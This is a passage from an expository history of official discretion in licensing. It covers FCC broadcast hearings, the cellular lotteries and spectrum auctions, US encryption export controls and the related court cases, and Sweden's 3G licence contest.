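An invented contest shows how much freedom the commissioners still had. Two companies, Alder and Birch, want a town's only FM frequency. Alder's owners publish the town's small weekly newspaper, have lived there for twenty years and would run the station themselves. Birch's investors own no other media, but they live elsewhere, and only one would move to town to work at the station. Suppose all the commissioners agree on these marks out of ten.

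| | Diversification | Owners' work at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 10 |
| Birch | 10 | 3 |

If a commissioner gives diversification 52 percent of the weight and owners' work 48 percent, Alder wins by 6.88 to 6.64. With a split of 60 to 40, Birch wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Both commissioners have followed the statement, since both treat diversification as the more important factor. The winner changes when the weight on diversification passes about 54 percent, and the FCC never said whether the right weight was above or below that.

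The commissioners may not agree on the marks either. The FCC warned that large media holdings elsewhere in a region could matter more than a weekly newspaper in the town itself. A commissioner who raises Alder's mark for diversification from 4 to 6 for this reason will prefer Alder even at 60 to 40. Real cases required similar judgments. In an early contest under the statement, the FCC gave no weight to a minority interest that two of one applicant's principals held in a small daytime station.

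### Owners on paper

Integration was the easiest factor to improve before applying, because a company can rearrange its shares faster than it can build a distinguished broadcasting record. An investor might put up 90 percent of the money for a station but not want to work there. That investor can become a limited partner without a vote, leaving all the votes to a general partner who promises to move to town and manage the station. If the FCC looks only at voting control, the application earns full credit for integration, even though the person who supplied most of the money will not work at the station.

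In a case before the FCC in 1992, an administrative law judge had concluded that an application in a young woman's name was really her father's. The judge found that he had used her as a "front" to gain the credit then given to female owners and to avoid a demerit on diversification. The losing side contested the finding. Disputes like this made hearings longer, because rivals stood to gain by questioning whether an owner intended to work at the station. In August 1988 the FCC sent twelve applicants for one FM station in Columbus, Ohio, to a comparative hearing. Five were still competing in January 1990, according to the FCC's *Initial Decision of Administrative Law Judge Edward J. Kuhlmann* (1990).

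Susan Bechtel applied for a new FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, without proposing to manage it herself, while her three rivals all promised that their owners would take part in management. In 1989 a judge awarded the permit to Anchor Broadcasting Limited Partnership. Bechtel argued that the preference for owners who managed their own stations made no sense, and the commissioners answered that she should raise the point in a rule-making proceeding. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1992, reasoning that an agency can adopt a policy statement without first inviting public comment, but must then be ready to defend the policy whenever somebody challenges it.

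The FCC then offered three defences. Owners who manage a station have better incentives than employees because their own money is at stake. They are likely to take more interest in the station than absentee owners. And because they are at the station, they find out sooner whether it is meeting the community's needs.

In *Bechtel v. F.C.C.* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that the integration preference was arbitrary and capricious, and therefore unlawful. The FCC had defended it with predictions, but after 28 years had no evidence that they had come true. The FCC had also done little to make the arrangement last, since a winner could sell the station after a year to a buyer who lived anywhere. The court soon set aside another permit awarded partly for integration credit, in *Mazo Radio Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

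Bechtel won because the FCC had written down its criterion. She could see which factor had counted against her and demand a reason for it, which was much harder for applicants who lost in the 1950s. Even so, the court did not rule until more than four years after the judge had chosen Anchor.

### Why incumbents kept their licences

A broadcasting licence lasted three years, and a rival could apply for the frequency when the licence expired. The FCC excluded these contests from the 1965 statement in a footnote, so older cases still governed them, and these strongly favoured the incumbent. In 1951 the FCC renewed the licence of a Hearst station with an unexceptional record, although the challenger did better on other factors, because nobody could be sure that the challenger would keep its promises. In 1963 the FCC required a newcomer both to show that its service would be superior and to earn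 a preference on another criterion.

From 1955 onward, the FCC received complaints that the television station WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, was suppressing the case for racial integration. Complainants alleged that the station had cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and shown a "Sorry, Cable Trouble" sign instead. Nearly 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black. In 1965 the FCC told WLBT to stop its "discriminatory programming patterns" but renewed its licence for a year without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1966 that members of the public could contest the renewal, and in 1969 it ordered the FCC to consider new applicants for the channel.

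In 1969 the FCC took a television licence away from an incumbent, WHDH in Boston. It found the station's service only average, applied the 1965 approach, and gave the channel to a challenger that was ahead on diversification and integration. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971), this was the first time the FCC had removed an incumbent by applying comparative criteria. The case was unusual because the company had earlier broken the FCC's rules on fair proceedings and had been operating on a four-month temporary licence, but it still alarmed other broadcasters. A trade magazine ran the headline "$3 Billion in Stations Down the Drain", and more than 100 members of the House and over 20 senators soon supported a bill to protect incumbents.

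While the bill was pending, the FCC gave broadcasters much of what they wanted. In its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), it promised to renew a station's licence if its programmes had "substantially" met local needs and it had no serious deficiencies. By "substantially" it meant solidly rather than minimally. If a challenger tried and failed to show that the incumbent had fallen short, the hearing could end before anyone examined the challenger's own plans. The FCC argued that if good service could not secure a renewal, few people would invest in good stations, and opportunists would provide minimal service for short-term profit. It also thought that relying on an incumbent's proven record was safer than relying on a challenger's promises.

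These are serious arguments, and the policy did make some demands on incumbents. A station could not keep its licence by improving after a rival applied, or by performing well only in the licence's last year. But the FCC was now applying two different tests to the same kind of record. Ordinary past service earned a company no credit when it applied for a new station, while solid but unexceptional service was enough to win when it applied to keep an existing one.

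The D.C. Circuit struck down the policy in *Citizens Communications Center*. Under the *Ashbacker* ruling of 1945, the FCC had to compare rival applicants before choosing one, and it could not avoid the comparison by considering only the incumbent. The court also pointed to the policy's practical effect, since nobody had filed a competing application for a television renewal in over a year. Applying for a station in a major market could cost as much as $250,000. At that cost, a challenger who expected a licence to bring in $5 million would need a better than 5 percent chance of winning to justify applying.

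The court accepted some advantages for incumbents and said that superior service should count heavily in their favour. The FCC then went back to deciding renewals case by case, and incumbents came to rely on what lawyers called a "renewal expectancy", a credit for past service that the FCC weighed against the challenger's strengths. The opinion in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* records how the FCC decided the contest over the Los Angeles station KHJ. The FCC found that the incumbent's service had not been superior and compared the incumbent with the challenger on integration and diversification, but the incumbent still won. Kahn judged that the case-by-case method consistently favoured incumbents, so the FCC no longer needed a written policy to protect them.

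Challengers therefore won very rarely. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) reports that the FCC first chose a challenger on comparative grounds 42 years after the Radio Act, and that only a handful of the thousands of licences had ever been revoked by the late 1990s. These figures leave out how many challengers tried, so they don't give a success rate, and many incumbents probably deserved to keep their licences. The 1970 policy is better evidence of favouritism than the low number of defeats, because it allowed an incumbent to beat a challenger whose stronger case nobody had heard.

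### One licence for the telephone company

By 1981 the FCC's main licensing problem was cellular telephony. The commission divided the country into 734 markets and planned two licences in each. It reserved one, known as Block B, for a local telephone company and left the other to firms outside that business.

The reservation was a clear written criterion that openly favoured incumbents. A telephone company could claim real advantages, such as experience running a network and connecting calls. But a company with the best application could have won an open contest, so the reservation mattered most when the company's application was not the best. It amounted to favouritism whenever an outsider would have served the public just as well.

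Ineligible firms looked for ways into Block B, much as absentee investors did in broadcasting, and officials again had to work out who really controlled a company that met the criterion on paper. In Louisiana, Maxcell, which was not eligible, took 49 percent of an applicant whose majority owner was. According to the FCC's 1992 account, an administrative law judge later found that one of Maxcell's principals had dominated the creation of a related applicant, La Star, while the president of La Star's other partner remained passive.

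### Four hundred thousand lottery tickets

The FCC used comparative hearings for the 30 markets it licensed first. It did not want to hold hearings for the other 704 and asked Congress for permission to hold auctions. Congress refused, but in 1981 it allowed lotteries for licences outside broadcasting. The FCC began using them in 1984 and assigned the remaining 1,408 cellular licences by lottery over the next five years.

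Each citizen could enter once in each market. Entrants were supposed to be telephone companies with the money and technical skill to build a network, but this requirement kept out few people. Firms known as application mills sold ready-made engineering plans and financial documents to thousands of newly formed "companies". The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, an average of more than 280 for each licence. The chance of winning must have been lower for the unreserved licences, since most entrants could not apply for the reserved ones.

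Hazlett estimates that this speculation cost between $500 million and $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application, and none of it improved telephone service. The lottery's design encouraged this spending, because people will keep entering as long as an application costs less than its expected value. If a licence is worth $6 million and an application costs $2,000, entering is profitable on average until there are 3,000 applicants, who together have spent the licence's full value. The actual waste was much smaller than the licences' later value, partly because their prices rose far beyond what the market had expected.

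Many lottery winners never intended to run a telephone network, and they quickly resold their licences to wealthy buyers for millions of dollars. Operators that wanted to cover more than one market then had to buy licences piece by piece. The FCC estimated in 1992 that assembling two national networks had probably cost over $1 billion in brokers' fees alone.

Estimates of the public's loss vary widely. Officials in the first Bush administration said the government had forgone between $46 billion and $80 billion. Those figures are based on market values around 1990, after cellular telephony had succeeded beyond most forecasts. Bidders in 1984 would have offered much less. Hazlett estimated the lost revenue at several times what applicants wasted, which implies a few billion dollars.

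The draw itself left officials no room to favour anyone, which was an improvement on the hearings. But ordinary citizens who won licences soon sold them privately to the highest bidder, so the lottery decided only who received the money from the sale.

### Why Congress waited until 1993

The delay in adopting auctions baffled economists. Coase had proposed selling frequencies in 1959, President Carter asked for auctions in 1979, and the FCC and the White House budget office requested them almost every year from 1981. Coase's explanation that lawmakers did not understand the alternative became less plausible each time Congress considered and rejected auctions.

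Hazlett argues that a sale would have upset the bargain he saw behind the Radio Act, because politicians valued their influence over broadcasters, especially as a source of favourable news coverage. An auction would also have weakened two legal arguments for government control of broadcasting. The Constitution forbids the government to direct what newspapers print, but in 1969 the Supreme Court allowed more control over broadcasters, partly because many more people wanted licences than could have them. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit added that the government could take an interest in a radio station's music because the station had paid nothing for its frequency.

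Hazlett compares the free licence to a Coors beer distributorship. Coors could not easily check whether each wholesaler handled its beer properly, so it gave wholesalers a profitable business that it could take away. A broadcaster with a free licence that it could lose has a similar reason to do what officials want. Officials seldom had to threaten anyone, because a disapproving speech by a commissioner could be enough. This practice was known as "regulation by raised eyebrow".

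Cellular telephony had no programmes to influence, so this account does not by itself explain why Congress chose lotteries for it. Hazlett argues that auctioning any licences would have led people to ask why broadcasters paid nothing for theirs. A lottery spared the FCC 1,400 hearings and, unlike an auction, did not establish that the value of a licence belonged to the Treasury.

By 1993 resistance to auctions had weakened. The new law exempted over-the-air radio and television and left existing licences alone. It directed the FCC to help small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or minorities win some of the licences, which kept some political influence over the results. Broadcasters had just gained a favourable cable law and were in a poor position to complain. Congress also wanted to reduce the deficit, and President Clinton, a Democrat, was taking unusual care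 to please Democratic committee chairmen. One of them, John Dingell, had objected in 1991 that only bidders with the "deepest pockets" would win, but two years later he supported auctions as a way to raise $7.2 billion for Clinton's budget.

The broadcasting exemption is the best evidence for Hazlett's theory, because broadcasting is where the theory says politicians had most to lose, but ordinary lobbying could also explain it. Broadcasters would have fought to keep free licences even if no politician cared about news coverage, and it is easy to list five favourable conditions for a single vote after the fact. An incident in early 1996 supports the specific claim about coverage. Three network executives said that Senator Bob Dole had asked them why he should give them a "$40 billion giveaway" while their reporting was hurting his approval ratings. Dole denied linking the two.

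New Zealand had moved faster than the United States. Its government hired consultants in July 1988 to study how to manage the spectrum, and its parliament passed a law based on most of their recommendations in late 1989. In *Coase and the New Zealand Spectrum Reforms* (2009), Jackson, who was one of the consultants, credits that law with the world's first spectrum auctions. The consultants modelled the new rights on land titles, with a public register of owners and the freedom to divide or sell a band of frequencies, although the law limited each right to twenty years. Jackson attributes the speed partly to New Zealand's single-chamber parliament, in which the cabinet normally has a majority. New Zealand also kept traditional licensing for much of the spectrum.

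The FCC opened its first auction on July 25, 1994, offering ten nationwide licences for narrowband wireless services such as paging. Bidding ended four days later after 47 rounds, with winning bids totalling $617 million. By April 1996 FCC auctions had raised more than $20 billion.

### What auctions left to officials

Officials who hold an auction still decide what to sell, who may bid and on what terms, and in the early American auctions these decisions could be worth billions of dollars.

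The FCC's first big auction of licences for mobile telephone service, which ended in March 1995, covered 99 of the 102 licences. The FCC had reserved the other three, under a "pioneer's preference", for firms it credited with developing the technology. Officials chose those firms on merit, which was much the kind of judgment that auctions were meant to replace.

The next large sale favoured small businesses, which could pay in instalments on easy terms. The winning bids totalled $9.27 billion even after early defaults. Bidders offered more than twice as much per megahertz as in the earlier sale, although the comparison is rough because the earlier total leaves out the three pioneer licences. Cheap credit probably encouraged some bidders to offer more than they could pay. Several winners declared bankruptcy, and the FCC relaxed the payment schedules to prevent more defaults. The written, public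 preference was meant to help newcomers, but it also rewarded firms that were willing to take risks with the government's money.

Dingell's worry about deep pockets was a weak argument for lotteries, since lottery winners sold to rich firms anyway. It has more force when one bidder already dominates the market. Suppose a town's only mobile telephone company earns $20 million a year. If a newcomer wins a second licence, it will earn $6 million a year and the incumbent's profit will fall to $9 million. The newcomer can afford to bid up to $6 million for each year of the licence. The incumbent can bid up to $11 million, the profit it would lose to competition, so it can win even if it leaves the frequency idle. Its bid is higher because it wants to avoid a rival, and that does not give it a better claim under a scheme meant to serve telephone users. A limit on how much spectrum one firm may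 hold would prevent this, but officials have to write the limit, and incumbents will lobby them about where to set it.

The largest favour to incumbents in these years came under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, by which existing television stations were to receive second licences, for digital broadcasting, without bidding or paying for them. There were about 1,500 of these licences, and estimates of their value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. Senator John McCain's proposal to sell them had failed by 64 votes to 25, and a similar proposal in the House failed by 408 to 16. In 1997 Congress authorised auctions for radio and television licences, but it exempted renewals and the new digital licences.

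## Export licences and the encryption dispute, 1949 to 2018

The United States has combined a long, precise list of goods with a loose test for deciding who may export them. It could instead have published a threshold and approved every shipment that met it, because an export agency, unlike the FCC with radio frequencies, rarely has to choose a single winner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. It was called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002. The State Department licenses weapons, using its own Munitions List.

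### From the control list to the President

An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, including one for computers and another for lasers and sensors. Each entry describes a kind of product and gives the reason for controlling it. An exporter who cannot tell whether a product is on the list can ask BIS to classify it, and BIS has 14 days to answer. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the product, destination, customer and intended use.

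Some listed goods can leave the country under a licence exception, a published rule that allows an export without an individual licence if it meets stated conditions. In the simplest cases, the exporter decides that the shipment meets the conditions and sends it. Officials make no decision beforehand, but they can penalise an exporter who misread the conditions.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for exports that the general rules do not restrict. It does this by sending the company an is-informed letter, usually because it fears that the goods will reach a weapons programme or a foreign military. These letters let BIS act before it has drafted a general rule, as it later did with makers of AI chips. But BIS does not publish them, so a competitor may not know whether it will receive one too, and outsiders cannot easily check whether BIS has restricted one firm while leaving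 another free to sell an equivalent product.

When an exporter needs a licence, the regulations usually set out how officials will review the application. In the late 1990s, the encryption regulations provided for "case-by-case" review of whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", according to a government brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. Almost any reason for refusal fits that test. For the destinations and uses that concern it most, BIS applies a "presumption of denial". Officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to change their minds without knowing what evidence would be enough.

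President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set the deadlines and appeals that still govern licence applications.

| Step | What the rules fix | What officials judge |
|---|---|---|
| BIS screens the application | 9 days to approve it, announce an intended denial, return it or refer it to other agencies | Whether each party is reliable, and what any intelligence about them means |
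| Defense, State and Energy review it | 30 days; an agency that misses the deadline has no objection | Whether the export threatens the interests each department protects |
| The chair of the Operating Committee settles disagreements | 14 days | Which agency is right; the chair decides alone |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, hears an agency's appeal | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide by majority vote | The whole case again |
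| The Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads, hears a further appeal | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide by majority vote | The whole case again |
| The President decides | 5 days to appeal, no deadline for a decision | Anything the President considers relevant |

The steps before an application reaches the President add up to 90 days, the order's overall limit, if everyone uses all the time allowed. An application can still take much longer, because the limit excludes the time an applicant spends answering questions and the time American officials spend consulting other governments or checking a foreign buyer. Under the regulations now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau also considers any failure to complete that check, so a foreign government's refusal to let inspectors in can hurt an exporter's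 chances.

The order does much of what Kenneth Culp Davis called structuring and checking. An agency that recommends a denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them, and officials from other departments can challenge the result. But only agencies can use the appeals in the table. The exporter may speak at an open session of the Operating Committee and, after a denial, may appeal separately within the Commerce Department. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so an exporter cannot sue an agency for taking 60 days instead of 30.

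Before refusing a licence, BIS must notify the applicant, cite the legal basis, name an official who can discuss the case and describe any changes that would lead it to reconsider. It must also give its specific reasons, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant receives more than the losing firms did in the imagined drone contest, but other exporters cannot learn from the explanation because BIS sends it only to the applicant.

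### What Congress kept out of court

The U.S. *Export Control Act of 1949* opened with Congress's finding that certain materials were still in short supply at home and abroad. The act also exempted export control from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to invite public comment on most new rules, governs their formal hearings, and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Exporters generally could not rely on that last protection, which Susan Bechtel used to defeat the FCC's preference for owners who managed their own stations.

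Congress passed new export statutes in 1969 and 1979 and kept the exemption from judicial review. The 1979 Act expired in August 1994, according to the Commerce Department's compilation *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001). Congress revived it in November 2000 and let it lapse again the following August. During these lapses, presidents declared national emergencies and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute did not contain the same bar on judicial review, so exporters may have been able to challenge licensing decisions in court.

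The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 Act and again exempted export control from public comment, formal hearings and ordinary judicial review, with narrow exceptions. Congress also said that licensing should follow the 1995 order, except that the Operating Committee could decide certain matters by majority vote, including those involving commercial communication satellites and emerging technology.

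The exemption can matter even in a criminal trial. In 1988 a federal appeals court heard the case of a defendant convicted of exporting laser mirrors without a licence. It held that judges could not review the Commerce Department's decision that mirrors of that type were on the control list.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey gave two main reasons for keeping disputes over export lists out of court. Exporters would otherwise sue whenever an agency found their product on a list, and the decisions involve foreign policy, for which judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility", as he put it, quoting a 1948 Supreme Court ruling. The second is a good reason for a judge not to decide whether a shipment would strengthen a hostile army, but a weaker one for refusing to ask whether a product fits the words of a published list or whether officials treated two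 identical shipments differently.

Licence applications are also confidential. The 1949 Act barred officials from disclosing information that an exporter had asked them to withhold, unless the head of the agency found that secrecy was against the national interest. The 2018 Act has a similar rule. The wording of the 1949 clause suggests that it was meant mainly to protect commercial secrets, and applications do contain these, such as customers' names, prices and technical details. But an agency could protect those and still publish anonymised reasons for its decisions, or approval rates by size of firm. Without such figures, outsiders can hardly test for favouritism.

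### Three suits over encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, did not want their targets to have strong encryption. By the 1990s, businesses wanted encryption to protect data on the internet, and academics were publishing research on it. The State Department still licensed encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks.

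In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. The department said he did not need a licence. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department said it was a munition. The department rejected both of his internal appeals, the second in June 1995, fifteen months after he had asked about the diskette.

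Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that was less than four printed pages long. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short, fixed-length code. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and designed Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could be turned into encryption. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said it did not restrict the paper after all.

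In late 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, but the rules remained strict. Putting encryption source code on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. Unlike other software, encryption software remained controlled even if it was already public. Clinton's order also allowed controls that promoted "key recovery", which gives someone other than the user a way to obtain the key, so officials could use export licences to influence what vendors built.

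Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were on the control list. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained any of the listed software.

### The prior-restraint argument

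A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful, for example by requiring a licence. American courts are especially suspicious of such licences when officials have no definite standard for granting them. An official can then refuse someone with unwelcome views and give a vague but lawful reason. Speakers may also censor themselves to please the official, and nobody will see what they left out.

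In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review the decision promptly. The censor, rather than the speaker, must go to court and prove that the material can lawfully be suppressed.

Judge Marilyn Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's encryption licensing was an unlawful prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in August 1997, but her order against enforcing them did not take effect while the government appealed.

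On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over that expression by letting them refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules also lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The 90-day limit meant little because an agency could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome.

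Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers, and that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work, without striking them down for everyone. His argument is stronger for commercial software than for Snuffle, which could not encrypt anything until the user added a hash function.

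Richey had reached the opposite result in Karn's case in March 1996, even though he assumed that source code was speech. The government restricted the diskette to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and had no objection to Karn's ideas, so Richey applied a more lenient test, which the government passed. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because a reader would have to type or scan the printed code before using it.

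Judge Richey saw no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith. Judge Fletcher thought that such evidence would be hard to find under a licensing system with no clear criteria, and that the system could silence people even if every official was honest. Fletcher's is the better argument about discretion, because a licensing officer who dislikes an applicant's politics can cite national security as easily as one with a real concern.

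Her remedy would have required the government to adopt a clearer standard, set firm deadlines and provide a route to court. But the argument protects only expression, so it would not have helped the exporter of laser mirrors.

### What became of the rulings

The Bernstein ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of the court's judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before they did, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel ruled in July 2003 that he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of his own to bring the suit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Because the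 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it is not binding precedent.

The appeals court also sent Karn's case back to a lower court in January 1997. Encryption's move to the Commerce Department had placed it under the emergency-powers statute, so the appeals court asked the lower court to consider whether it could now review Karn's claim that the decision was arbitrary. The appeals court did not rule on the constitutional questions. The government replied that judges still had no authority to review the decision.

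A district judge first ruled against Junger, finding that encryption source code was too functional for constitutional protection. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. National security could still outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them. The court did not decide whether the licensing system was a prior restraint, and told the lower court to consider the new rules first.

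### Published conditions in January 2000

The White House announced a new policy on September 16, 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion and two weeks before the court withdrew it. The risk of losing the lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but software companies also wanted to sell abroad, and the government gave commerce and privacy among its reasons.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on January 14, replaced much individual licensing with licence exceptions.

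| What the exporter had | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| Public source code, free of royalties on products made with it | E-mail the web address, or supply a copy, by the time of export |
| A "retail" product, for any customer | Get the bureau to review and classify the product once |
| Any other finished encryption product, for customers outside government | Get the same review, then ship without individual licences |
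| A product not classified as retail, for a foreign government | Apply for a licence |

None of these exceptions covered exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

A product could count as retail if shops sold it, if the maker designed it for individual consumers, or if it sold in large volume by mail, telephone or internet. It also had to have encryption that users could not easily change, need no substantial support, and be neither customised for a particular buyer nor large-scale network equipment. A developer could check most of these conditions in advance. Some judgment remained, because the bureau gave no figure for "large volume" and said that products with equivalent functions would also count as retail.

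The rule also allowed an exporter to ship to customers outside government 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, unless the bureau objected. Under the old system, an official could hold up a sale by doing nothing, but now the sale could usually go ahead without a response. The bureau could still suspend this right if a review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion".

In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) loosened the controls further, allowing exporters to ship mass-market products with stronger encryption to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

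### Large vendors and small developers

Licensing by official judgment probably favoured large vendors over small developers. A company with licensing staff could learn from its earlier applications which products officials would accept, and could spread the cost over many sales. Karn and Bernstein each corresponded for long periods with the State Department about a few pages of code. Both cared enough to sue, so their experience may not have been typical, and developers who gave up or never applied left few records.

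Large vendors were uneasy too. Fletcher quoted a 1996 report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, in which vendors said they were "effectively at the mercy of" the regulators and so had reason to keep their complaints quiet. This is good evidence that discretion discouraged criticism, but it does not show that vendors got better treatment for keeping quiet.

Karn alleged unequal treatment more directly, complaining that the State Department had let at least one other applicant export digital source code for some of the same algorithms. If the two applications were otherwise alike, this would closely fit the definition of favouritism. However, Richey did not base his ruling on the comparison, and the applications may have differed in ways that outsiders cannot see.

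The clearest gain for small developers in the 2000 rules was the exception for public source code. A student could now publish a program like Snuffle without a lawyer or a licence by sending a notice that the bureau estimated would take five minutes. A small firm selling a finished product still had to prepare a technical submission, but it no longer needed a separate licence for each ordinary foreign customer.

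Other parts of the rules favoured established companies. American firms could send any encryption technology to their foreign subsidiaries without review, which helped only firms with subsidiaries. Companies could export already approved products to non-government customers without another review, while a newcomer's product might have to wait 30 days. These advantages had reasonable explanations, since officials had already examined the older products and a transfer within one company seems less risky than a sale to a stranger. They were also much smaller than the old advantage of knowing what the licensing officers wanted.

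Established companies also had more opportunity to influence the drafting. The Bureau of Export Administration showed selected industry groups a draft before publication. It did not have to consult the public, but it invited comments afterwards. About a dozen of the 19 commenters it listed were large companies or industry groups, among them IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup. Small developers may have had less need to comment, since the published rule already gave them the exception for public source code. Researchers would need approval rates and waiting times for similar products from large and small firms, before and after January 2000, to measure who gained overall. Confidentiality rules prevent them from seeing most of the applications.

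## Mobile and satellite spectrum, 2000 to 2026

European governments awarded most of their licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which carry data as well as calls, in 2000 and 2001. Some held auctions, while others held a beauty contest, in which officials judge written proposals instead of bids. *Allocation of 3G mobile licences in selected countries worldwide*, a table from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a nominal fee for Finland's four licences and a total of about $46 billion for Germany's six.

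### Sweden's published criteria

In May 2000 the Swedish regulator, the Post and Telecom Agency (PTS), invited applications for four national licences. It believed Swedish law ruled out auctions and lotteries, because the grounds for a licence had to serve the aims of the telecommunications act. It chose a two-stage contest, which Hultén, Andersson and Valiente describe in detail in *3G Mobile Policy*.

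In the first stage, each applicant had to show that it had enough money, a workable network design, a credible business plan and relevant expertise. Any number of applicants could pass. In the second stage, PTS awarded points for how much coverage applicants promised and how soon they would provide it. An applicant earned one point for every full 10,000 residents covered and one for every full 30 square kilometres, but points for area could not exceed 20 percent of the points for population. PTS specified the signal strength that counted as coverage, measured outdoors 1.7 metres above the ground. Applicants could calculate their second-stage scores before applying.

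According to Larsson's *Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making* (2008), Sweden's telecom regulator, PTS, could have set a coverage requirement itself but feared that a high one would discourage applicants. It instead let applicants compete on how much coverage they promised. Ten applied, including the country's three established mobile operators.

| Applicant | Planned cost, billion kronor | Base stations planned by end of 2003 | Result |
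|---|---|---|---|
| HI3G | 36.9 | 20,184 | Won |
| Europolitan (incumbent) | 27.5 | 20,000 | Won |
| Orange | 19.7 | 8,635 | Won |
| Tele2 (incumbent) | 17.7 | 10,186 | Won |
| Reach Out Mobile | 15.8 | 5,238 | Failed stage one: project organisation, slow rural service |
| Mobility4Sweden | 15.3 | 8,760 | Failed stage one: later financing |
| Broadwave | 14.7 | 4,700 | Failed stage one: coverage, finance, business plan, expertise |
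| Telenordia | 14.0 | 7,200 | Lost in stage two |
| Tenora | 11.2 | 7,550 | Failed stage one: finance, reliability |
| Telia (incumbent) | 6.8 | 4,100 | Failed stage one: weak signal, slow service |

PTS gave no points for spending, yet the four winners were the four applicants with the largest budgets. A random draw would produce that result one time in 210. Sweden had avoided an auction partly to spare operators a large payment to the state, but its contest still favoured the firms willing to commit the most money.

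Telia's defeat surprised almost everyone. It had 51 percent of Sweden's mobile subscriptions, and the government still owned 70 percent of the company. PTS concluded that Telia would need three times as many rural base stations as it had proposed to build if it was to provide the coverage it promised. With the proposed number, video calls would not work in more than half of the network. Telia's president, Marianne Nivert, found it "very peculiar" that PTS did not think her company worthy of a licence, according to The Irish Times' *'Surprise' as Telia misses out on award of licence*.

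The result is good evidence against a simple bias toward incumbents, since a state agency turned down an incumbent that the state mostly owned. The other two incumbents did win, but a random draw of four from the ten would include at least two of the three incumbents a third of the time.

PTS still had plenty of discretion in the first stage. It doubted Telia's cheap plan but did not object to HI3G and Europolitan each building 700 base stations a month, or to HI3G spending more than five times as much as Telia. In the second stage, PTS had almost no discretion. All four winners promised to cover nearly everyone by the end of 2003 and received the maximum score of 3,977. Telenordia promised 98 percent coverage and scored 3,940, less than 1 percent lower. Hultén and colleagues ask what PTS would have done if a fifth applicant had also scored the maximum.

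Telia, Telenordia and Reach Out Mobile appealed, and a county court upheld the award in June 2001, six months after PTS announced it. The court thought that PTS's method of comparing coverage maps with population statistics seemed "unscientific", but found that PTS had applied it acceptably in this case.

### What the Swedish winners built

Telia failed to win a licence, but within weeks, in January 2001, it agreed to build a shared network with Tele2, which had won one. By May the other three winners had also agreed to cooperate. The licences allowed this, because each holder had to cover only 30 percent of the population with its own radio equipment.

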